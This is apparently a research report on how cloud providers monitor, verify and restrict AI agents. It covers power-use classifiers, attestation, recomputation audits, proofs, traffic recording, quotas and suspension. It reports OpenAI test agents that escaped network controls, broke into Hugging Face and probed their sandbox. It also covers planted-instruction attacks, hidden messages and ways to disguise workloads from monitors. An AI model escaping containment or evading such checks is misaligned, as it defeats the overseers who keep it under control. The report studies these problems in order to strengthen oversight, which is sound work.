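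An operator can blur the rhythm in power use by varying the amount of work in each cycle. The most extreme version of this disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise raised the compute needed for the same result to nearly double or more. Kimpson and colleagues tested their method on simulated power data, not on measurements from a real data centre. It would also flag any other machinery with a similar rhythm.

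Together, the three studies give good evidence that a provider can recognise undisguised training on chips it knows well. The evidence for whole data centres is weaker because it comes from a simulation, and none of the studies tested a classifier on a cloud company's real customers.

### Telling agents from other inference

None of the three experiments tested whether a classifier can separate agents from other inference. Rahman and Tajdari's inference runs included language models, image classification, speech recognition and image generation, but agents were not a category. Gargiulo and Kulp treated inference as a single class, and so did Kimpson and colleagues.

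There is also little reason to expect these methods to work on agents. They rely on features of training that inference lacks, such as the parameter update. A server performs the same kind of calculation whether it runs a model for an agent or a person. In both cases it handles many requests together and adds or removes some at every step, so its power use has no regular pattern.

A system called WAVE comes somewhat closer. Rahman and Tajdari report that it distinguished families of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, using detailed counters for each small program the chip runs. Reading those counters added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. No provider could do this continuously to paying customers. Telling kinds of inference apart also isn't enough to recognise agents, because an agent may use the same model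 as a chatbot.

Ansari suggests that providers of managed services could also log which groups of parameters, called "experts", a large model uses for each request, since the pattern may distinguish tasks such as writing code and recalling facts. Ansari expects this to be feasible within two to three years, though none of the surveyed vendors offers it. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from these patterns, so the logs could be almost as sensitive as the prompts.

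Agents work with limited supervision, but even a perfect detector of tool calls would not show a provider how much supervision there is, because it takes place away from the server. Apart from the pauses, the requests may look nearly the same whether a programmer approves every command or has gone home for the night. The purpose of the work is even harder to infer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether providers can tell from this kind of data that an inference workload involves malicious cyber activity.

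*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the signatures of training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge. An agent that learns while it works, for example, would mix a great deal of inference with occasional updates to the model. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether classifiers could detect training hidden among inference in this way. A classifier trained without any disguised examples caught 52 to 60 per cent of it, while one trained on other disguises caught 87 to 100 per cent.

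The practical alternative for rented machines is to require large customers to declare whether they run agents, then check their declarations against their bills and network traffic. This would help with honest customers and catch careless lies, but a provider would struggle to disprove a customer's false claim to be running a popular chatbot.

### What "deployable" means in Ansari's ratings

Ansari is more optimistic about managed services, based on what vendors already sell. The preprint covers 20 mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. It draws on academic papers and vendors' documentation. Ansari examined the documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail, and AWS's more briefly.

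Ansari rates fifteen mechanisms "currently deployable", expects two more to be ready within about two to three years, and thinks another two need five to ten years of research. The deployable monitoring mechanisms are token counts, separate counts for cached input and reasoning, records of the region that served a request, and the tracing of requests to accounts. Ansari calls one mechanism, measuring the energy used by each request, speculative because no vendor offers it.

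The second rater agreed with five of the seven randomly chosen ratings and was one step more cautious about the other two, which concerned signed tool calls and the monitoring of models' reasoning. Agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Neither figure is precise, because the sample included only seven ratings.

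"Deployable" means only that a major provider sells the underlying technology. For example, Ansari counts reports of models' test results as deployable because vendors have tools that produce them. But no vendor signs the results cryptographically, so an outsider has to trust whoever ran the test. One of the tools, OpenAI's evaluation platform, is due to become read-only on 31 October 2026 and to close a month later. The regional records show where a service routed a request but don't prove which machine processed it. Ansari also based the ratings on documents, not on trials of whether the mechanisms catch misbehaving agents.

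Ansari separately judges how well the 20 mechanisms would work against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a highly capable one. Against a deployer with the resources of a state, none is adequate and 17 are inadequate. Such a deployer can run models on its own servers, where no outside company counts tokens or filters answers.

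The remaining three mechanisms (attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) partly protect against that deployer. Ansari includes rate limits because a deployer would still need a commercial platform to operate at a large scale. This seems to overrate them, since a state with its own data centres and an open-weight model wouldn't need anyone else's platform.

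## Proving which model and software ran

A customer who pays for a large model can't tell from the answers whether a smaller model wrote some of them. A regulator who receives a log of an agent's tool calls has a similar problem, because the company that sent the log could have edited it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money unnoticed: serving a smaller model, storing parameters at lower precision, dropping part of a long context, or returning an old answer to a similar question.

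Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed it. The paper also cites tests of companies that served the open-weight model Kimi K2. By a rough measure of how the model called tools, some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference version. An agent built on one of those services might behave quite differently from the one its developer tested.

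There are three ways to check a provider's claims without relying on its word. The hardware can sign a statement about the software it loaded, someone else can repeat part of the calculation, or the provider can supply a mathematical proof.

### How attestation works

Attestation is the method in which the hardware signs the statement. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe the basic exchange:

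1. The chip has a private key that never leaves its security module. The verifier receives the matching public key in advance.
2. The hardware measures the software it loads. A measurement is normally a hash, a short string calculated from the whole program, which comes out differently if anyone changes even one character.
3. The security module signs the measurement with the private key.
4. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that this particular chip signed the report, then compares the measurement with the value it expects.

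The verifier usually also sends a random number for the chip to include in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

The verifier needs an expected hash to compare with the reported one. If the software is public, the verifier can inspect it and calculate the hash independently. If it is secret, the verifier needs a hash from the developer or from an auditor who has examined the program. A match then shows only that the same program is running, because a hash doesn't describe what the program does.

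A measurement also describes the software only at the moment it was loaded, so someone who controls the machine could alter the program in memory afterward. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this by shielding the memory from the machine's operator, so attestation is most useful for software that runs inside one. The verifier still has to trust the chip maker. Song points out that the verifier relies on the maker's master keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to eavesdropping.

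### Extending attestation to accelerators

Cloud companies already rent out confidential virtual machines, which are servers whose memory the processor protects from the cloud company. But this protection covers only the main processor's memory. The model's parameters and the agent's prompts also sit in the accelerator's memory, where the cloud company's software could reach them.

Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode that closes this gap. The protected server first requests the accelerator's own attestation report, which covers its identity, its firmware version and whether the confidential mode is on. The two then set up encryption keys and encrypt everything that passes between them. The accelerator rejects any request that arrives outside this channel.

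This works for a model that fits on one accelerator, but a large model needs eight or more, and these constantly exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 can encrypt its link to the main processor but would probably need extra hardware to encrypt its direct links to other accelerators. They thought later generations might include that hardware.

Many accelerators also lack such a mode. According to Song, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't support this kind of attestation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) says that only specific Nvidia hardware does. If Song is right, much of the hardware that Google and Anthropic use can't produce these reports.

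### Attesting a whole agent

An agent's behaviour depends on its scaffold, its tools and the rules it works under as well as its model, so we would learn little about an agent from even a perfect report on its model. Bodea, Misono and colleagues built a system called Omega that tries to cover all of these (*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, 2025). They assume that the cloud company may be hostile and control everything on the machine except the protected environment.

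Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine with three levels of privilege. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the other software as it starts. The platform runs at the middle level, along with an orchestrator that starts agents and checks their actions. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level. No agent has direct access to the network, so every message to a tool or another agent must pass through the orchestrator.

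Measuring everything again for each task would be slow, so Omega reuses earlier measurements. The user checks the hardware, the accelerator and the platform once. When somebody first uses an application, Omega measures its code, its model and the developer's policy. After each task, it measures only the user's request, the user's policy and the result, then combines these with the stored values in a signed report. The report lets the user check which agent and model produced an answer, and under which policy. Bodea and colleagues used an automated tool to prove that the protocol guarantees this, provided that the hardware's own attestation works.

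A policy is a list of conditions that a tool call or message must meet. For the agent that books a flight, it could allow calls only to two named airlines, set a maximum price, permit one purchase and require the user's confirmation before payment. The orchestrator enforces the policy where the agent cannot interfere, and returns an error when a call breaks it. It checks only calls and messages, not the model's other output, because harm comes from actions and the agent can act only through tools and other agents.

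Omega also keeps a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It records when agents start and stop, what tasks they receive, every request to the model, every tool call, every message between agents and every policy decision. The user gets the relevant part along with the result. A regulator could check the log later, and attestation would show that a genuine copy of Omega had produced it. Chan and colleagues want deployers to keep this kind of activity log, but a reader of Omega's log would not have to trust the deployer.

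### What Omega costs and how well it works

Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can store most of these results, which reduces the added time to about 0.2 seconds per task. Checking a tool call against the policy took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5 per cent of the time the model needed to produce the call.

On tasks such as managing a shopping account, each turn took 36 per cent longer on average with Omega than with agents in ordinary containers, the lightweight packages that cloud companies normally use. Turns took 7 per cent longer than with ordinary virtual machines, but Omega was faster than a design that gave each agent its own confidential machine. These results are less favourable than the paper's introduction, which says that Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems.

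The accelerator's confidential mode reduced the model's output by less than 3 per cent, although Guo and colleagues cite about 20 per cent for the H100. The difference may be due to the test, which sent only one request a second to a model with 8 billion parameters. A heavily loaded server might slow down more.

Bodea and colleagues also tested the policies against planted instructions that tried to make agents leak data, repeat a purchase or misuse privileged tools. The attacks succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of attempts without a policy and in none with one, although in one of the five categories this relied on a person refusing to confirm the action. The researchers wrote each policy with the attack in mind and used simulated tools. The experiment is good evidence that Omega enforces the rules it is given, but it doesn't show that ordinary users would write the right rules.

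The prototype also lacked the separation into privilege levels and the measured start-up described above, and nobody has yet demonstrated the complete design. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the separation would add at most 0.03 per cent to the running time.

Researchers have broken some trusted execution environments by using physical access to the hardware, and Intel and AMD have replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. Omega excludes physical attacks too, even though it treats the cloud company as a possible attacker. That company controls physical access to the servers, so in practice the user still has to trust whoever guards the hardware.

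### Checking by recomputation

A verifier with its own copy of the model can run the same request again and compare the results. This needs no special chip, but the results often differ even when the provider is honest. Computers round off results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to the same question over 1,000 runs, on settings that should have removed all randomness. Once two runs differ by a single token, everything after it may differ too.

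Verifiers avoid this by feeding the original prompt and the provider's answer to the model together, instead of generating a new answer, and looking at what the model would have predicted at each position. Since the text is fixed, small differences can't build up into a different answer. The model can also process all the positions at once, which is much faster than writing the tokens one by one.

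*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer, because rounding affects large numbers least. Each record takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of what the full set of values would need. The verifier recalculates these numbers and accepts small differences.

In tests with four models on two types of chip, TOPLOC detected every change of model, every change of prompt and every reduction from 32-bit to 16-bit precision, with no false alarms. One of the altered prompts only told the model to praise tacos. These results may overstate TOPLOC's accuracy, because Ong and colleagues set its thresholds after studying the errors in these same tests. They also found that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model were hard to tell apart.

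TOPLOC has a more serious weakness for agents. The recorded values show that the right model processed a text, but not that it generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could produce any text it liked, run the genuine model over it, and get a perfect score. For instance, the provider could write a tool call by hand and present it as the agent's decision.

### Reproducing the random choice

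Karvonen and colleagues address this with a method called Token-DiFR. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. A verifier who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the provider should have chosen. In the experiments, the verifier's and provider's choices matched for over 98 per cent of tokens.

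When they disagree, the size of the disagreement matters. Let *v* be the token the verifier would choose and *p* the one the provider sent. The method calculates

*d* = (score of *v* + *T* × noise of *v*) − (score of *p* + *T* × noise of *p*),

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If the totals are 9.51 and 9.50, *d* is 0.01 and rounding explains it. If they are 9.5 and 4.5, *d* is 5 and the provider probably did something else. The verifier averages *d* over many tokens, since a single one rarely settles the matter.

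A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed internal values, as TOPLOC does, but needs less data for the same accuracy. The table shows how many output tokens each method needed to separate honest from altered output almost perfectly.

| What the provider changed | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored at 4 bits instead of 16 | about 300 | 2 to 4 |
| KV cache stored at 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | about 4, or up to 20 for the noisiest model |

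Token-DiFR requires the provider only to agree on the seed. It works less well when the verifier must allow for several kinds of chip. With a mixture of A100s and H200s, its standard score could not reliably detect a small rise in sampling temperature in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, or a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. It detected both when the provider and verifier used the same hardware. The tests covered models of up to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading agents.

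### Who can do the recomputing

Recomputation requires the model's parameters, the full prompt and, for Token-DiFR, the seed. A customer can therefore check a cloud company that serves an open-weight model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a working system in which strangers' computers generated text to train a shared model. The project's own machines used TOPLOC to check batches up to 100 times faster than the strangers' computers could generate them. The project rewarded valid batches and penalised invalid ones.

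Customers of closed models can't repeat the calculation themselves, because the developer won't give them the parameters. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that customers repeat selected parts of it inside a trusted execution environment. This could keep the parameters secret, but customers would again have to trust the chip maker. Two governments that wanted to check each other would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak the models, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order".

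An auditor without the model's parameters can ask the service short questions and compare the spread of its answers with the spread from a trusted copy, such as the developer's own service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes an audit that uses at most a few hundred output tokens. However, a provider that recognises the audit questions could send only those to the genuine model.

A provider might also cheat by preparing its evidence after it learns which answers the auditor will examine. To prevent this, *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) has the provider publish a hash of its internal records before the check begins. The provider can't change the records afterwards without changing the hash. The method added at most 2.1 per cent to the cost of serving the model.

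### How many requests to check

Repeating every request would roughly require a second data centre, so verifiers check a random sample. Suppose a provider alters 1 per cent of requests and a verifier checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an honest request, so the chance of catching at least one altered request is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95.

The result doesn't depend on how many requests the provider handles, so 300 checks work as well for a billion requests as for a million. A few checks can therefore catch cheating that would take a lot of effort to hide.

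This calculation assumes that every check of an altered request detects the alteration. Guo and colleagues consider a much less favourable case, in which the provider alters 10 per cent of requests and a check detects only 1 per cent of the altered requests it examines. Each check then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an altered request, and about 3,000 checks give the same 95 per cent confidence. Their system, IMMACULATE, sends the requests used for checking disguised as ordinary ones, and the provider must then prove how it produced the answers. They report that this slows the service by less than 1 per cent.

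Sampling gives good protection against a provider that quietly serves a cheaper model, because such a provider has to cheat often to save money. Guo and colleagues assume that it does so on at least 10 per cent of requests. But an agent can do serious damage with one tool call, such as a payment, and sampling gives almost no protection against a provider that tampers with just one. If a provider altered one request in a million, 300 random checks would have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding an altered request. A verifier would do better to check all the high-stakes calls and sample the rest.

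### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret parts, such as the model's parameters. The verifier doesn't need to have the model or trust the chip maker, so in principle this method is ideal for closed models.

Cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations still take far too long to produce for every step of every agent. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed two steps of 986 and 803 seconds for each calculation with a 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues estimate that those steps would take about 23 and 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. Newer systems are much faster, but Song reports that FlashProve, which he considers the most efficient, has a proving time per chip 71 to 93 times as long as a server with eight H100s needs to read the same text.

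These systems also prove the output of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version can give different answers from the model that served the customer, and then even an honest provider can't produce a valid proof for the answer it gave.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, lets the real model run normally, then proves a random selection of its calculations. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a single accelerator. The work is a preprint by one researcher. Under the system's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. A tool call that empties a bank account might be 30 tokens long, so even the stricter setting could miss it in a long answer.

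### Why a valid proof does not show safe conduct

Even if all of this worked perfectly, a regulator would have proof of which agent, model and policy had run, but would not know whether the system had behaved well.

An attestation report would be equally valid whether the agent made the right tool call or failed to. When Bodea and colleagues tested Omega, an agent built on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B made the right call 99 per cent of the time in normal conditions and 71 per cent when someone had planted malicious instructions. With the policy in force, the second figure rose to 81 per cent. In the remaining 19 per cent, the policy stopped the attack but the agent still failed to do what the user wanted. A smaller DeepSeek model made the right call only 27 per cent of the time.

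A policy also can't exclude every harmful act that uses permitted tools. An agent allowed to email colleagues can send them false information. And the evidence covers only what happened on the machine. Song's proofs do not cover whether a tool returned true information, and a log entry that the agent asked for a refund doesn't prove that the customer received one.

Proof of identity does link testing to use. If an auditor has tested a model, attestation can show that the same model is now running and that nobody has replaced it or removed its restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that trusted execution environments could also let developers prove, without showing anyone the model, that they ran particular safety tests. This is better than relying on a company's word, but the assurance is only as good as the tests, and agents in use meet situations that no tester thought of.

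### Completeness

A larger gap is that every method so far starts with something the provider chooses to present. A company could attest 100 agents, answer every question about them honestly, and run another agent on a server it never mentions. To rule this out, it would have to prove completeness, meaning that it has declared all its activity. O'Gara and colleagues raise this problem for training, where a developer could report on some of its chips and conceal the rest.

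A verifier may want to confirm that nothing undeclared ran in a particular data centre, or that no undeclared chips are running elsewhere. These two tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers have proposed several ways to do the first.

One approach is to account for the chips' time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data centre keep a register of what its chips do. Verifiers would check the register, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs, and then show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden project. Without these reruns, a company could say that a job took twice as long as it did and use the spare time for something else. O'Gara and colleagues add that meters inside the chips could sign their own totals, although an owner might tamper with the meters.

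The following example shows why this suits training better than agents. A data centre with 10,000 H200 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose that verifiers can account for 99 per cent of them, which would be an excellent result. The missing 72,000 chip-hours are equivalent to 100 chips running all month. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform

100 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>23</sup> operations,

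a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody could have trained a frontier model in the gap. But by Nvidia's figures, 100 H200s can run 140 coding agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 100 of the newer GB300s can run 5,750. The verifiers would need to account for nearly every chip-hour before they could say that no undeclared agent had been at work.

### Recording the traffic

An agent usually has to communicate to have any effect, so its messages may be easier to find than its use of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would record a hash and a time for all traffic. If the verifier later asked about some of that traffic, the company would have to show which declared job had produced it, and the verifier could detect false data because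 it wouldn't match the recorded hash.

The paper offers a schematic design, not a working device. The design would also miss activity that stays inside a cluster. An AI developer's own agents might write code and run experiments there for weeks, and send out nothing except a finished model. Outsiders already know the least about these internal agents.

Verifiers could look for such activity by placing recorders inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers network taps that log random samples of the data entering and leaving each accelerator or server. The verifier would then check whether the declared programs account for the samples. If undeclared agents produced 0.1 per cent of the data, then by the same sampling arithmetic, about 3,000 random samples would probably include some of it.

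Taps on individual chips would show the most, but according to the paper they would probably be very difficult to install because the connections carry terabytes a second. Taps between servers are easier to add but show less. If an agent's model fits on one server, they might capture little beyond its prompts and answers.

An undeclared agent could also hide its messages in the output of a declared one. Recomputation makes this harder, because if a verifier knows the seed and can predict over 98 per cent of the tokens, the provider has little freedom to choose words that carry a hidden message. *DiFR* cites a separate study of this use, whose first author, Roy Rinberg, also worked on *DiFR*.

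With enough equipment, a company could probably give good evidence about everything that ran in one building. It would have to accept recorders on its network and let someone rerun its work, which few companies would do without a legal duty or a treaty.

### Chips that nobody declared

None of these methods helps with chips in another building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not cover undeclared hardware, and the other methods also depend on knowing where the hardware is. The proposed international register of chips would help, but it would not list smuggled ones. Making chips stop working without a renewed licence would also help, but only if makers built this function into new chips, and millions of accelerators already in use lack it.

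The gap may be tolerable for training, because a hidden training run for a frontier model would need so many chips and so much electricity that other countries would have a fair chance of noticing it. A hidden group of agents would be harder to notice, since it needs only one server or a few gaming cards in a spare room.

A company or country therefore can't realistically be expected to prove that it runs no other agents, but it could prove more limited claims. A hospital might ask its cloud provider to show that only approved agents ran on the servers holding patient records. A bank might require an attestation report from every agent that connects to its payment system. The bank would then know about the agents that used the connection, though not about agents elsewhere, and it would not need every chip owner to cooperate.

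## How cloud providers can limit or stop agents

A cloud company can refuse a customer, cap what the customer uses, or switch machines off. It can do most of this without reading anything the agents write, but knowing when to act is harder. The table compares the main restrictions. None of them stops an agent running on the user's own hardware, where only the owner can set such limits unless the chip itself has an off switch.

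| Restriction | What triggers it | Speed | Cost to legitimate users | Where a provider can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission checks | A new account or a request for more capacity | Before anything runs | Delay, paperwork, wrongful refusals | Managed services and rented machines |
| Quotas and spending caps | Use above a set amount | Seconds if metered live, hours if based on bills | Real work stops without warning | Managed services; on rented machines, only the number of chips |
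| Limits on outside connections | Contact with an address that isn't allowed | Immediate | Agents can't reach sites they need | Rented machines; managed services that also run the tools |
| Region limits | A request from or to an excluded place | Immediate | Travellers and staff abroad lose access | Managed services and rented machines |
| Permission checks | A tool call that breaks a rule or needs approval | Under a second for software, much longer for a person | Interruptions and false alarms | Managed services, in part |
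| Suspension | An alert, a complaint or a breach of terms | Minutes to carry out, sometimes weeks to decide | Everything in the account stops | Managed services and rented machines |

### Admitting customers

A know-your-customer check happens before any agent runs. The provider can turn a customer away or give it a small quota until it has built up a record. Cloud companies commonly limit how many accelerators a new account can rent. These limits help against an unknown customer who wants 10,000 chips, but a single eight-chip server can run ten or more agents, so even a cautious starting quota leaves room for a harmful agent.

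An agent might also try to rent cloud servers itself. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself and keep running without help. The best agents could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled with identity checks, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. The tested models date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

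A more recent incident suggests that an agent may not need to open an account. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used login credentials that other people had accidentally left on the public internet. They also used an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone. Identity checks on new customers would not have stopped the agents from using either one.

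Human attackers also use other people's accounts. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* summarises a report by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, about a group that stole credentials for AI services. In such cases, the provider has verified the customer, but someone else is using the account. Verification also delays honest new customers, and a student or a very young company may lack the documents that a strict check requires.

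### Quotas and spending caps

Mandiant's report describes a case in which a cap would have helped. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests from one program to another) in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted ongoing business transactions.

The agent made at least 250 calls a minute, at about $3.30 each. A limit of 60 calls a minute would have held the loss to about $12,000 an hour. A hard spending cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agent after about 300 calls, in just over a minute.

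A usage cap can stop an agent quickly only if the provider counts usage as it happens. Cloud billing data can lag by hours, so a warning based on it may arrive after an agent's runaway loop has ended. Many budget tools also only send warnings unless the customer configures them to do more. Hard caps can interrupt legitimate work, because a call count doesn't distinguish a runaway loop from a busy day. For example, a shop that reaches its monthly limit during a sale would lose its customer-service agent while demand is high.

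On rented machines, the provider can limit only how many chips the customer has, and the customer's agents can run on those chips continuously.

Quotas work less well against deliberate harm, which may require very little activity. According to a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that the intruding agents took in roughly 108 hours, an average of fewer than three a minute. The true number was probably higher, since investigators could count only the actions they recovered. Much of the activity also came in bursts. Still, a quota of 60 calls a minute, which slowed down the accounting agent, might never have affected an attack at this average pace.

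*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by Cyera, a company that sells data security, collects 137 incidents in which agents caused real-world damage. Deleted data and destroyed code account for 65 or 69 of them, and financial harm, which includes runaway bills, for 10 or 19, because the study gives two figures for each. On either count, the most common kind of damage is one that an agent can cause with a single command that uses little compute.

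Customers can also get around a quota by spreading requests over many accounts, which Ansari lists among the ways users can work against a control. According to Help Net Security, Google's threat researchers have seen attackers build relays and automatic registration systems to avoid safety filters and billing limits on commercial AI platforms. Quotas therefore depend partly on admission checks that can detect when one customer is behind many accounts.

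### Limits on outside connections

A provider that runs the network can restrict which addresses a server contacts. Cloud companies already do this in a small way by blocking outgoing email from new servers to prevent spam. A stricter approach for agents is to block everything except a list of approved destinations. For example, an agent that books flights might be allowed to reach only two airlines and a payment company. The rule takes effect immediately, and the provider can apply it without reading any messages.

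A cloud provider can block an agent from individual websites only if the scaffold runs on the provider's machines. If the scaffold runs on a laptop, the provider of a managed service could still cut off the model.

Harmful traffic can also go to an approved destination. In one of Mandiant's tests, security staff got a company's internal assistant to copy sensitive code to an account the staff controlled on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The company had approved GitHub because its programmers used it. Allowing only particular GitHub accounts would have been safer, but somebody would have had to keep the list of accounts up to date.

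The OpenAI incident shows another weakness, which is that blocking direct internet access may not contain agents. The agents in the tests that led to the attack had no direct access, but they could use an internal service that downloaded software packages from the internet. They exploited flaws in this service to get out. OpenAI has since barred high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly, except through a cached service for specific tasks. It has also put two separate layers of network controls around such work, so that one faulty control should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

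Blocking connections can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. In May, for example, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not open. It spent a long time looking for another way and tried to compromise the package service. Agents need a safe way to report that a task is impossible, which a network rule can't provide.

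### Region limits

Providers can refuse requests from certain countries, or keep a customer's work in particular data centres. These rules take effect immediately, but country blocks inconvenience employees who travel, and a customer restricted to one region can't use spare chips in another when its own is full.

Location-based restrictions work reasonably well on companies that want to follow the rules. They are weak against anyone else, because a provider usually judges location from an internet address and billing details, and traffic can pass through a machine in a permitted country. In July, OpenAI's agents used an application on Modal as a relay, so a service at the other end would have seen the address of Modal's machine, with no sign that OpenAI was running the agents. The restrictions don't affect a user's own hardware unless it calls a service that applies them.

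### Permission checks before tool calls

A permission check examines each tool call before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person for approval. Software can run these checks quickly. Omega, the system built by Bodea and colleagues, took about 40 milliseconds per check. A person may take hours, and someone who has to approve dozens of calls a day may stop reading them.

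OpenAI offers a check of this kind in Codex, its coding agent. In "auto-review" mode, a second model examines any call that needs elevated permissions and either asks the user to confirm it or blocks it. The reviewer was not running during the July incident, because the tests that month were meant to measure what the models could do without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later ran the reviewer on some of the records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it ran them knowing what had gone wrong.

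Whoever runs the scaffold is in the best position to check an agent's tool calls. A managed model service can withhold a tool call that its model proposes, but once it has sent the call, it can't stop the scaffold from carrying it out. If the service also runs the tools, it can refuse to execute the call. On rented machines, the customer controls the whole loop, and the cloud company can only recommend checks.

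Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. Ansari points out that fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, can remove these refusals, while controls on the platform outside the model can remain. This is an advantage of managed services over rented servers, where a customer can fine-tune an open-weight model and remove the outside checks as well.

Filters on managed services can also block defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first sent the intruders' commands to leading commercial models for analysis. The providers' filters rejected the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Hugging Face says it is not arguing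 against safety measures on hosted models, but it recommends that defenders keep a capable model of their own ready. A small company without suitable hardware would find this harder.

### How Microsoft cut off a customer

Suspension is the most powerful restriction and the simplest to carry out, but finding enough evidence to justify it is difficult. The best-documented example involves data storage and AI services rather than agents, but it shows what a cloud company can learn about a customer without looking at their data.

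On 6 August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review nine days later and noted that its standard terms prohibit such use. On 25 September, its president told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli Ministry of Defense's subscriptions, including those for cloud storage and AI services.

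Smith (2025) explains in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not look at the customer's content. They found that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of *The Guardian*'s report. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access under its privacy commitments.

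The decision therefore rested on an outside tip and usage records that matched it. The records alone would hardly have been enough, since many customers store large amounts of data in the Netherlands. Even after the review was complete, nobody had examined the contents of the data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones*.

The usefulness of business records also depends on the employees who explain them. An earlier internal review had cleared Microsoft. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by a human rights institute that works with companies, attributes this partly to the best-informed employees telling the reviewers the least. Microsoft has since promised stricter checks before signing contracts with security agencies.

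The cut-off came fifty days after the newspaper report. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* cites sources who say that the unit moved the archive, which they put at up to 8,000 terabytes, out of the country within days of the report. Intelligence sources said that the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to requests for comment.

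Agents would be much easier to move than that archive. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier estimate takes up about 525 GB, roughly 1/15,000 of the archive's size. A customer could copy the model in seven minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a provider gave notice, or investigated publicly for weeks, a customer with an open-weight model would probably leave before being cut off.

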